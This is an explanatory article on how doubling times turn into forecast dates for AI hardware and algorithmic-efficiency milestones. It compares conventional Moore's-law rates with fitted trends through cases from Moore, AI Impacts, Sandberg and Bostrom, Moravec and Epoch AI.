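# Dating AI hardware and efficiency milestones with two growth scenarios when the trend is disputed

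## How a doubling time gives a date

Forecasts about computing and artificial intelligence (AI) often give a date, such as the year when a dollar will buy a stated amount of computing, or when developers will be able to train a given system with a thousandth of the arithmetic it takes today. Most of these dates come from a short calculation. The forecaster takes the present level of some quantity, assumes that it changes by the same factor every year, and calculates how many years it will take to reach a stated level, the milestone.

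The calculation is easy, but the growth factor is usually hard to settle because researchers who measure the same quantity with different data get different factors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites two such findings about AI training. In one line of work, the arithmetic needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of about 3 a year; in a later estimate, the factor is about 6. A thousandfold saving takes 6.3 years at the first rate and 3.9 years at the second. Forecasters who can't tell which estimate is right often compute a date from each and present the two dates as a range.

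One of the two rates is often a rule of thumb, typically the two-year doubling known as Moore's law. A fixed-rate scenario is a projection that adopts a doubling time by convention and holds it constant. An observed-trend scenario continues a rate fitted to measured data over a stated period. The two-scenario range is the interval between their dates.

### The waiting time

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time in which it doubles. For a cost or a requirement that falls, the equivalent is the halving time. Write d for the doubling time, C for the current level and M for the milestone. After t months of steady growth the quantity stands at C × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to M and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the time from now until the quantity reaches the milestone:

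waiting time = d × log₂(M/C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. (For a falling quantity, the ratio becomes C/M.) A thousandfold gain takes 9.97 doublings. That is about 20 years at 24 months per doubling, or 6.6 years at 8 months. A forecast made in October 2026 would therefore give 2046 or 2033.

Research groups report growth in different units, so a forecaster has to convert two rates to the same unit before comparing them. A doubling time of d months is a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d). Doubling every 24 months therefore means growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, or 41 per cent, and doubling every 8 months means a factor of 2.83. Conversely, d is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of growth rates, shows the same trend in three units. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold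 a year, which is a doubling every 9 months, or 0.40 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

Mistakes are easiest to make when converting a percentage growth rate to a doubling time. In the history *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) fitted a curve to the density of 43 memory chips and reported an improvement of about 31 per cent a year, or a doubling around every 26 months. But 31 per cent compounded once a year gives a doubling time of 31 months. Mollick probably meant that 0.31 is the exponent of a continuously growing curve, which roughly matches the 26 months and gives a yearly gain of 36 per cent. Over a thousandfold gain, doubling times of 26 and 31 months give dates about four years apart.

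When two scenarios share a starting level and a milestone, dividing one waiting time by the other cancels the logarithm in the formula. The ratio of the waiting times therefore equals the ratio of the doubling times, whatever the milestone. With doubling times of 24 and 8 months, the slow scenario always takes three times as long to reach the milestone as the fast one.

The gap in years does depend on the target. It equals the difference between the two doubling times multiplied by log₂(M/C), so it grows with the logarithm of the distance. Each further factor of ten adds the same 4.4 years to the gap between these two scenarios:

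| Gain needed | Doublings | Wait at 24 months | Wait at 8 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 19.9 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 19.9 | 39.9 years | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |

Forecasters can also get the target wrong. If the true milestone is k times the assumed one, each date moves by d × log₂(k), where d is the doubling time. The same error in the current level moves the dates equally far in the opposite direction. A tenfold error moves the date by 6.6 years in the 24-month scenario but only 2.2 years in the 8-month one. Even in the 24-month scenario, the target for a thousandfold gain would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to move the date as far as a wrong choice between 24 and 8 months would.

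With an 18-month doubling time, which Tuomi describes as the popular version of Moore's Law, the formula shifts the date by five years for a tenfold error in the target. Tuomi gives a much smaller figure in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical study of the law, where he writes that order-of-magnitude errors about the ultimate limits of chips would change when those limits take effect by at most a few months.

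### Moore's two rates

The best-known conventional rate in computing began as a fit to very little data. In any given year, the cost per component was lowest at a certain number of components per chip, because chips with fewer wasted packaging and chips with more were too often defective. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten more years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964.

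In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and he forecast that this number would reach 65,000 in 1975. That increase takes log₂(65,000/50) = 10.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year the formula gives a date in the summer of 1975. But the same article supports a slower rate. Tuomi reads its cost curves as putting the number at about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. A fivefold rise in three years is a doubling every 15.5 months, which would have moved the 65,000-component chip to 1978.

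Mollick calls Moore's forecast quite accurate. Tuomi is less impressed, because the newest chip in Moore's later chart was a 16,384-bit memory that Moore plotted at roughly 32,000 components and then treated as having 64,000 in his calculations. But when the count doubles every year, a factor-of-two error shifts the date by only one year. So even by Tuomi's count, the forecast was about a year early over a ten-year span, which is respectable for a line through five points.

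Moore revised the rate in a 1975 speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into contributions that multiply. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", because designers had learned to fill the chip with components instead of isolation and wiring. He expected chip area and line width to keep improving as before, but allowed cleverness at most one more factor of four because there was little empty space left to fill. Larger chips and finer lines together make a factor of 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore himself estimated that the slope might approach a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

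Moore correctly predicted that doubling times would settle near two years, but chips had fewer components than he projected. He had expected a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, to provide the remaining gains from clever design over the next few years. These memories were sensitive to natural background radiation and failed as products, so, according to Mollick, the slowdown came almost at once. A forecaster who started from Moore's projected level for 1980 and applied the correct two-year doubling time would have dated every later milestone too early.

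After 1975 the doubling time became a convention, but its quoted value varied. Tuomi traces how writers in the 1980s began to quote 18 months for the doubling of transistors, and how others then applied that figure to processor power and, in the 1990s, to computing power at a fixed cost. Moore rejected this version in Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore*, saying "I never said 18 months". The chips he counted had also changed. In 1965 he meant the chip with the cheapest components, and by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips that existed. "Moore's law" in a forecast therefore needs a definition of what doubles and how quickly. A thousandfold gain takes about 15 years if the doubling time is 18 months and 20 years if it is 24 months.

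One reason to take a conventional rate seriously is that an industry may plan around it. Mollick finds that memory chip makers kept to the expected pace from the late 1970s on because falling behind was expensive. Costs fell quickly with volume, so a company that came late to a new generation had to sell at prices its rivals had already pushed down. American firms that tried more ambitious designs for the 64K generation lost the market to Japanese firms that upgraded their old designs and shipped on time. Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all. He argues that loose definitions and selective data made it look accurate after the fact.

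A forecaster can learn from this dispute without settling it. If Mollick is right, an economic mechanism produced the two-year rate in one industry, under one kind of competition. Someone who applies that rate to a different quantity, such as the efficiency of an algorithm, is using it without the mechanism that produced it. If Tuomi is right, there is even less basis for applying the rate elsewhere.

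New data can correct a fitted rate, but the rate depends on the period and products the analyst includes. The period is often short. Epoch AI, for example, bases one recent estimate for AI chips, a doubling of performance per dollar every 1.7 years, on twelve quarters. Both kinds of scenario also assume that the doubling time d stays constant until the milestone, but Moore doubled the d in his own forecasts after ten years. If d changes, the true date can fall outside both scenarios.

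### Chips and algorithms together

Moore's method of splitting growth into factors also works for AI, once a few terms are defined. Compute is an amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second.

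Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it for graphics chips, using purchase prices in 2024 dollars and counting operations on 32-bit numbers, which have about seven decimal digits of precision. Newer chips often run faster on less precise numbers, so an analyst who counts those operations instead can find a different trend in the same hardware.

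Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the FLOP needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown report as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

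Gains in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many FLOP and the training run needs half as many, the run costs a quarter as much. Price-performance that doubles every 24 months grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, and algorithmic efficiency that doubles every 16 months grows by a factor of 1.68. Together they grow by a factor of 2.38 a year, which is a doubling every 9.6 months. At these rates, the cost of a fixed result falls a thousandfold in 8 years. The same fall would take 20 years with better chips alone and 13 years with better algorithms alone.

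An efficiency gain can be multiplied by a hardware gain only when the two measurements don't overlap. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest, DawnBench, in which the price of training a network to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. That 184-fold drop came from better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware, so multiplying it by a hardware trend would count the improvement in chips twice.

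Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Hernandez and Brown explain it by imagining that developers had matched the models of 2018 only by scaling up their 2012 methods with more compute and data. Between those years, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because the 25-fold figure comes from image recognition, while the largest runs trained models for other tasks.

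Genewein and colleagues do the same calculation with yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They cite Hernandez and Brown among their sources for the factor of 3, but a 16-month doubling time is a factor of 1.7 a year. A factor of 3 a year would have produced a gain of about 2,200 over the seven years in which Hernandez and Brown measured a gain of 44.

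The disputed factor is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If it is 1.7, effective compute grows 6.3-fold a year and takes 3.8 years to grow a thousandfold. With the later estimate of 6, it grows 22.5-fold a year and takes 2.2 years. Algorithmic efficiency alone would take 13.3 years or 3.9 years to improve a thousandfold at the same two rates. The gap is smaller for effective compute because hardware and spending account for much of its growth in both scenarios, provided that spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

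## When a computer matches a brain for a worker's wage

One of the oldest milestones in AI forecasting is the year when a computer can do as much arithmetic as a human brain for the cost of employing a person. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, calls such a computer human-level hardware, and its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) dates the milestone using two growth rates. The date matters if hardware progress is much more important to AI than software progress, because human-level AI should then arrive at about the same time as the hardware.

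### A wait of −14 to 41 years

AI Impacts starts from an estimate that the brain performs between 1 × 10^16 and 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It then assumes a worker who earns about $100 an hour and a computer that lasts three years. Paying that wage around the clock for three years would cost $2.6 million, so the computer can cost that much. Dividing the brain's speed by this sum gives a target of 4 billion to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. To compete with someone who earns $10 an hour, hardware would have to be ten times cheaper.

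AI Impacts assumed that current hardware, as of 2017, delivered 0.3 billion to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar. It used growth rates of 16 to 78 per cent a year, based on its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). The fast rate is the long-run trend over the previous quarter century, a tenfold gain every four years, or a doubling every 14 months. The slow rate comes from recent graphics chips, whose peak speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The 16 per cent rate is near the slow end of that estimate and means a doubling every 56 months.

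The recent rate is the less certain of the two. Katja Grace of AI Impacts called the search for prices and speeds "a real mess". Grace (2017) explains that a long-run chart covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, so the trend is still visible even if some data points are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Over a few years, errors that large could hide all the progress.

AI Impacts used the usual waiting-time formula, with yearly growth in place of a doubling time. The longest wait pairs the hardest target with the weakest hardware, which has to improve 433-fold. That takes 41 years at the slow rate of 16 per cent a year. The shortest wait pairs the easiest target with the best hardware, which is already 7.5 times better than it needs to be. The formula therefore gives a wait of −14 years, which means that hardware improving at the slow rate would have crossed the target 14 years earlier,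 around 2004.

AI Impacts used the slow rate at both ends. The fast rate gives a much narrower range, which lies entirely inside the slow one:

| Yearly growth | Easiest target, best hardware | Middle values | Hardest target, weakest hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (long-run trend) | −3.5 years | 3.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 16% (recent trend) | −14 years | 14 years | 41 years |

(The middle values are geometric means, 23 billion FLOP/s per dollar for the target and 3 billion for the hardware.)

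The slow rate produces both the earliest and the latest dates because slower growth lengthens the time between 2017 and the milestone in either direction. If hardware had already passed the target by a factor of 7.5 in 2017, slower growth means that it reached the target earlier.

A negative wait depends on how fast hardware improved in the past. The −14 assumes the slow rate throughout, but AI Impacts had evidence for that rate only from about 2011. If growth before then was 78 per cent a year, the crossing would have come about 8 years before the forecast instead of 14.

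### Rate, target and starting price

At the table's middle values, switching between the two growth rates moves the date by about 10 years. At the slow rate, the date is 23 years later for the hardest target than for the easiest, and 31 years later for the weakest 2017 hardware than for the best. At the fast rate, these gaps shrink to 6 and 8 years. The growth rate wouldn't affect the date for hardware that had just reached the target.

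The largest contribution comes from the price of hardware in 2017. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, updated 2017) puts the price of a billion FLOP/s between $0.03 and $3. Graphics chips working on 32-bit numbers ranged from $0.03 to $0.30. Top supercomputers cost $3, which was also the group's 2015 estimate for graphics chips. AI Impacts didn't believe that graphics chips had become 10 to 100 times cheaper in two years, so it attributed the difference to error and noise and kept $3 as the upper limit. Counting only the 32-bit graphics chips would have cut the longest wait from 41 years to 25.

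AI Impacts warned that the width of the range may not mean much. It repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input instead of endpoints, and got −14 to 22 years. The upper end fell because random draws rarely combine the hardest target, the weakest hardware and the slowest growth. A much wider set of brain estimates gave −31 to 99 years. AI Impacts weighted the narrow set at 60 per cent and the wide set at 40, and arrived at a 30 per cent chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come later. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

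### The range against later prices

Checking the forecast against newer chips requires choosing a number format, and 32-bit peak speed is the closest match to AI Impacts' cheapest 2017 prices. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, has a 32-bit peak of about 105 trillion FLOP/s, or 52 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That is 13 times the easiest target and 40 per cent of the hardest. AI Impacts estimated that peak figures were anywhere from slightly optimistic to ten times too high, and the card would meet the easiest target even if its real speed were a tenth of its peak. It would pass the hardest target if measured in a less precise format that ran 2.5 times as fast.

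The same card provides little evidence about which growth rate was right. Performance per dollar had grown by 8 per cent a year if measured from the best 2017 hardware, but had more than doubled every year if measured from the weakest. Because the starting price is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the card is consistent with both of AI Impacts' rates and with rates outside them.

The milestone looks further away at the prices developers pay for computing than at list prices, which leave out the rest of the computer and its electricity. Programs also rarely reach peak speed. According to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about a 2020 forecast, AI researchers in 2020 could buy about 10^17 FLOP for a dollar. An hour of brain-level computing would then have cost $360 at the low estimate of the brain's speed and about $12,000 at the high one. At those prices, human-level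 hardware had not arrived by 2020, even on the easiest target.

### Measuring the brain by its messages

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* also estimates how fast the brain moves information, on the theory that communication limits large computers more than arithmetic does. It uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts how many links of a large network a machine can follow each second. In the brain, the links are synapses. Multiplying 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The fastest machine in the November 2014 rankings reached 23 trillion, so it was already within the brain's estimated range.

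Computing at this speed cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and the price had to fall by a factor of 47 to 1,700 to reach $100. AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years, which gives a wait of 7 to 13 years. The wait is counted from the 2014 rankings, so the milestone would arrive between about 2021 and 2028.

This range is much narrower than −14 to 41 years only because AI Impacts used a single growth rate and a single price, so the whole six-year spread comes from the target. If the price of TEPS had instead fallen tenfold every 12 years, the rate the group later found in one set of graphics-chip prices, the wait would have been 20 to 39 years. AI Impacts said it was fairly unsure of the growth rate, but the range doesn't include that uncertainty.

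The two forecasts also use the same brain estimate. The 2017 target in FLOP/s comes from converting the TEPS figure at a little over 500 FLOP per traversed edge, so agreement between the forecasts is weak confirmation. Both assume that following one link in a benchmark is equivalent to one spike crossing a synapse, and both ignore communication inside neurons.

Targets from other researchers spread the dates much further, over 46 years, even with the same trend. Grace (2015) applied the same rate, tenfold every four years, to several of them, again with a $100-an-hour worker. A low estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec implied that hardware had become cheaper than the worker in about 2009. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations a second gave a date of around 2019, and estimates for simulating the brain in detail gave dates from 2027 to 2055.

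### The brain emulation roadmap

The estimates for detailed simulation come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report on scanning a particular brain and running a faithful software model of it. The computing power required depends on how much detail the model needs. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s. Modelling the electrical behaviour of small compartments within each neuron would need 10^22 FLOP/s, and adding the chemistry of metabolism would need 10^25 FLOP/s.

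Sandberg and Bostrom deliberately used two trends to get an overall range. Supercomputer performance per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years, while ordinary commodity computers took 6.4 years. They listed the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing on each trend. Their supercomputer dates, however, don't follow from their own formula:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, recomputed | Commodity trend |
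|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| Electrical compartments | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |

The supercomputer trend starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost roughly $100 million. At that price, $1 million would have bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. The published dates instead match a starting point of 10^15 FLOP/s, which corresponds to a $100 million budget. Correcting this moves each supercomputer date about seven years later and leaves the commodity dates unchanged.

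After the correction, the choice of trend moves the date by 16 years for spiking neurons and 35 years for metabolism. The choice between those two levels of detail moves it by 26 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that exact requirements were unnecessary because a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years. That is fair for one tenfold increase, but the first and last rows of the table are seven tenfold increases apart.

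The 2020 price of computing partly tests the two trends. That price was 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 1 billion FLOP/s per dollar over a three-year hardware life. The commodity trend predicted 0.26 billion and the supercomputer trend 18 billion. The actual figure fell between these twelve-year predictions, but they differed by a factor of 70. The comparison is loose because the supercomputer data come from a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers.

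Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later replaced the two trends with a simulation of 100,000 random scenarios. For each scenario, he drew the level of detail an emulation requires, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing power. He also drew dates for the scanning technology and for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives when the hardware, scanning technology and neuroscience are all ready.

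The median date was 2064 when he fitted computing power with an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, and 2115 with a pure exponential. The exponential gave the later date even though it never levels off, because it followed the slower long-run trend, while the S-curve could follow the faster growth after 2000 before it flattened. Switching to a different historical dataset mattered far less than changing the curve, moving the S-curve median only to 2059.

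The S-curve medians also exclude the scenarios in which hardware never became good enough, which made up 20 per cent of the main scenarios and 51 per cent of those using the alternative dataset. Among the main scenarios that succeeded, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. So in more than two-fifths of them, computers were powerful enough before anyone could emulate a brain. Sandberg stressed that these shares depend heavily on his own guesses.

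### Moravec's forecast

Moravec had been making forecasts of this kind since the early 1970s, when he put the brain at about 1 trillion operations a second (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10 trillion by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, then scaling up by the number of neurons. He predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030.

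Moravec raised the target again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He estimated that matching the retina took about 1 billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he put the whole brain at 100 trillion. He expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s, for about $1,000. His target had grown tenfold since the 1980s and his budget had shrunk tenfold, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed.

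The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec said it would. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about $6 million, to build a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second. A $1,999 graphics card released in 2025 performs about 100 trillion. If a 32-bit operation counts as an instruction, that meets his 1998 target at twice the price he predicted. Neither machine led to the humanlike robots he had expected from computers that powerful.

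Accounts of this episode often make Moravec's record look worse than it was. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has a fictional Moravec project strong AI for about 2010. Astral Codex Ten repeats the date and adds that computers reached the projected power in 2008. In his own retrospective, Moravec ties his 1980s forecast to a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030. He also explained in 1998 that nobody would use an early $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when it could run valuable physics simulations.

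Moravec had some evidence for linking hardware to ability. Robot vision programs could track a white line at 1 million instructions a second and follow a road at 100 million. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 trillion. These examples support the claim that machines do more as computing gets cheaper, but they are much weaker support for the claim that machines match people at 100 trillion, since that figure assumes software about as efficient as the brain.

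One explanation for the missing AI is that Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a humanlike system, but training one by current methods takes far more. Ajeya Cotra included this difference in her 2020 forecast. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison itself. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that matching the brain's operations per second is no better a guide, because nobody knows how the brain uses its computation or how the first human-level AI will use its own.

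That objection means forecasters can't infer an AI date directly from a hardware date, but passing the milestone can still be informative. Grace pointed out in 2015 that if the world had clearly passed human-level hardware without human-level AI appearing, forecasters could reject the view that only hardware matters. In 2017, AI Impacts thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the hardware already existed, and it counted the absence of human-level AI as some evidence that software matters too.

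## How fast AI chips get cheaper

In 2017, AI Impacts used two growth rates, under which price-performance doubles every 14 or 56 months. Researchers have since used better data and found doubling times of about 20 to 30 months, a range that includes the two years of Moore's law.

### Three measurements

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI analysed the prices and speeds of 470 graphics chips (GPUs) that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It measured speed in 32-bit operations and gave each model equal weight regardless of sales. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

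For the 26 GPUs in the data that were common in machine-learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, close to the two years of Moore's law. Epoch AI still considered two years too aggressive. It suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time rather than faster hardware progress. The confidence interval was also wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, because the sample was so small.

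In 2026, Epoch AI estimated quarterly sales of 24 AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, covering makers including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so these data don't rule out Moore's rate.

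The twelve quarters of data mostly reflect one change of chip generation. Price-performance rose at 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then at roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimated doubling time is therefore 12 years if the rate is fitted to the first half of the data and one year if it is fitted to the second.

A longer comparison gives some support to the average. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, is about 200 times as powerful as its 2016 P100 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, which again works out at a doubling every 1.7 years.

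The third measurement, from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers only Nvidia, with data on 102 datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. The paper's headline doubling times, 1.43 years for 16-bit operations and 1.67 for 32-bit, are for chip speed without accounting for price. Launch prices rose by about 15 per cent a year. For the 68 GPUs with a known price, speed per dollar grew 40.8 per cent a year in 16-bit and 31.3 per cent in 32-bit, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years. Using 1.43 years for price-performance would put a hundredfold fall in the price of computation four years too early.

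| Measurement | Chips | Operations counted | Prices | Weighting | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit | From existing datasets, no stated inflation adjustment | Each model equal | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years |
| Same study, machine-learning GPUs | 26 GPUs | 32-bit | As above | Each model equal | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips | Speed multiplied by bits per number | Purchase prices in 2025 dollars | By spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
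| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 16-bit | Launch prices, no inflation adjustment | Each model equal | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| Same study | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 32-bit | As above | Each model equal | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |

### Number formats and prices

The number format can change the rate more than the choice of chips. A 2019 analysis by Bergal, which Epoch AI reviewed in its 2022 study, gave a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations and 3.0 years for 16-bit ones. Counting a faster kind of 16-bit operation, which combines multiplication and addition, cut the doubling time to 1.8 years, but Epoch AI distrusted that figure because it rested on nine data points. A hundredfold improvement takes 29 years at the slowest of these rates and 12 at the fastest.

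Epoch AI's 2022 figures leave out AI developers' move to shorter number formats and to tensor cores, which are parts of a chip specialised for multiplying grids of numbers. In a later comment on *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, a summary of that study on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors wrote that 32-bit speed was the wrong measure for modern machine learning and that they now thought true growth was probably faster than Moore's law.

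But some of that extra growth can happen only once. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the doubling time for the speed of 47 machine-learning chips at 2.3 years, and found that switching from 32-bit operations to 16-bit ones on tensor cores made chips another ten times faster. A tenfold gain spread over the 18 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied averages 14 per cent a year.

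Their 16-bit trend includes this switch, because it uses 32-bit speeds for the years before 2016, when Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware. Anyone who extends the two-year doubling time into the 2030s is assuming that designers will find more gains of that size. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that they will, because they expect diminishing returns from shorter numbers and from joining several pieces of silicon in one processor.

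Epoch AI's 2026 measure removes much of the effect of number format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the product stays about the same.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, shows how much the choice of what to compare can change the measured growth rate. The law originally described a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. In 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold gain over eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. He compared the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with the newer B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when at least half the numbers in each small group are zero.

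Shorter number formats account for a factor of about four in Huang's comparison, and sparsity for another two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Chip prices also rose, so Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 with the GB300 shows only a 37-fold gain per dollar. A forecaster who used Huang's doubling time of 0.8 years for price-performance would expect a given improvement in half the time that Epoch AI's comparison implies.

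How chips are priced matters less. Without the adjustment for inflation, Epoch AI's 2026 rate falls from 49 to 45 per cent a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 to 1.9 years. Epoch AI also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because neither sold its chips to outsiders during the period. This makes them look cheap beside Nvidia's, whose prices include a large profit, but most of the spending went on Nvidia's chips, so they dominate the average.

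### A hundredfold fall in price

If the milestone is the year when computing on AI chips costs a hundredth of what it does now, reaching it takes log₂(100) = 6.64 doublings of price-performance. That takes 11.3 years at a doubling time of 1.7 years, 13.3 years at the 2 years of Moore's law, and 16.3 years at 2.46 years. Counted from October 2026, the milestone arrives in early 2038, early 2040 or early 2043.

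Moore's law, the conventional rate, gives a later date than Epoch AI's 2026 measurement but an earlier one than its 2022 measurement. A forecaster therefore can't assume that Moore's law is the cautious choice.

The range from 2038 to 2043 also leaves out the uncertainty within each study. The 2026 interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years per doubling gives waits of 9.3 to 15.3 years. That six-year spread is wider than the five-year gap between the dates for doubling times of 1.7 and 2.46 years. For the 26 machine-learning GPUs in the 2022 study, the wait ranges from 10 to 21 years.

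### The case for a shrinking doubling time

Some forecasters think all these rates are too slow because they are measured over too short a period. They cite a chart by Ray Kurzweil that plots the best price-performance of each era from the 1890s onwards. According to *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), Kurzweil argues that the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every two years through five changes of technology, and every year in the most recent 30 years.

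In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, added a $270 AMD graphics card to the chart. It fitted a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking and had reached 0.93 years by 2023. The post forecasts that computing will become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with 10 times on an ordinary exponential.

Putting 0.93 years into the waiting-time formula would misstate this view, because that was the doubling time at only one moment in 2023. Holding it constant gives only a 185-fold gain in seven years. For a thousandfold gain in that time, the doubling time would have to keep falling, to about 0.54 years by 2030 if it shrank by the same percentage every year. On that path, a hundredfold gain takes 5.1 years and a millionfold gain takes 11.5 years, compared with 6.2 and 18.5 years if the doubling time stays at 0.93 years.

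That path is much steeper than the historical trend. By Kurzweil's account, the doubling time took most of a century to fall from two years to one, but on this path it would nearly halve in seven years. When a reader asked how the curve could produce a thousandfold gain, the author replied that they had fitted it by eye and that the number was rough, but still guessed the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

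The best argument for the long view is that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A study of GPUs covers only one technology, possibly as it levels off and shortly before something better replaces it. The author adds that ordinary exponential forecasts made at any time in the past century would have been too pessimistic.

The long fit, however, does not show what will replace GPUs or when. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, for separate technical reasons. Extending the curve by a decade assumes that another replacement will arrive in time to continue the trend, and the author concedes that it might not.

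However, other recent data suggest that price-performance has been improving more slowly. A former chip designer replied to the post with figures for how long each hundredfold gain had taken: 6 years up to 2003, 9 years up to 2012 and 11 years up to 2023. These correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years.

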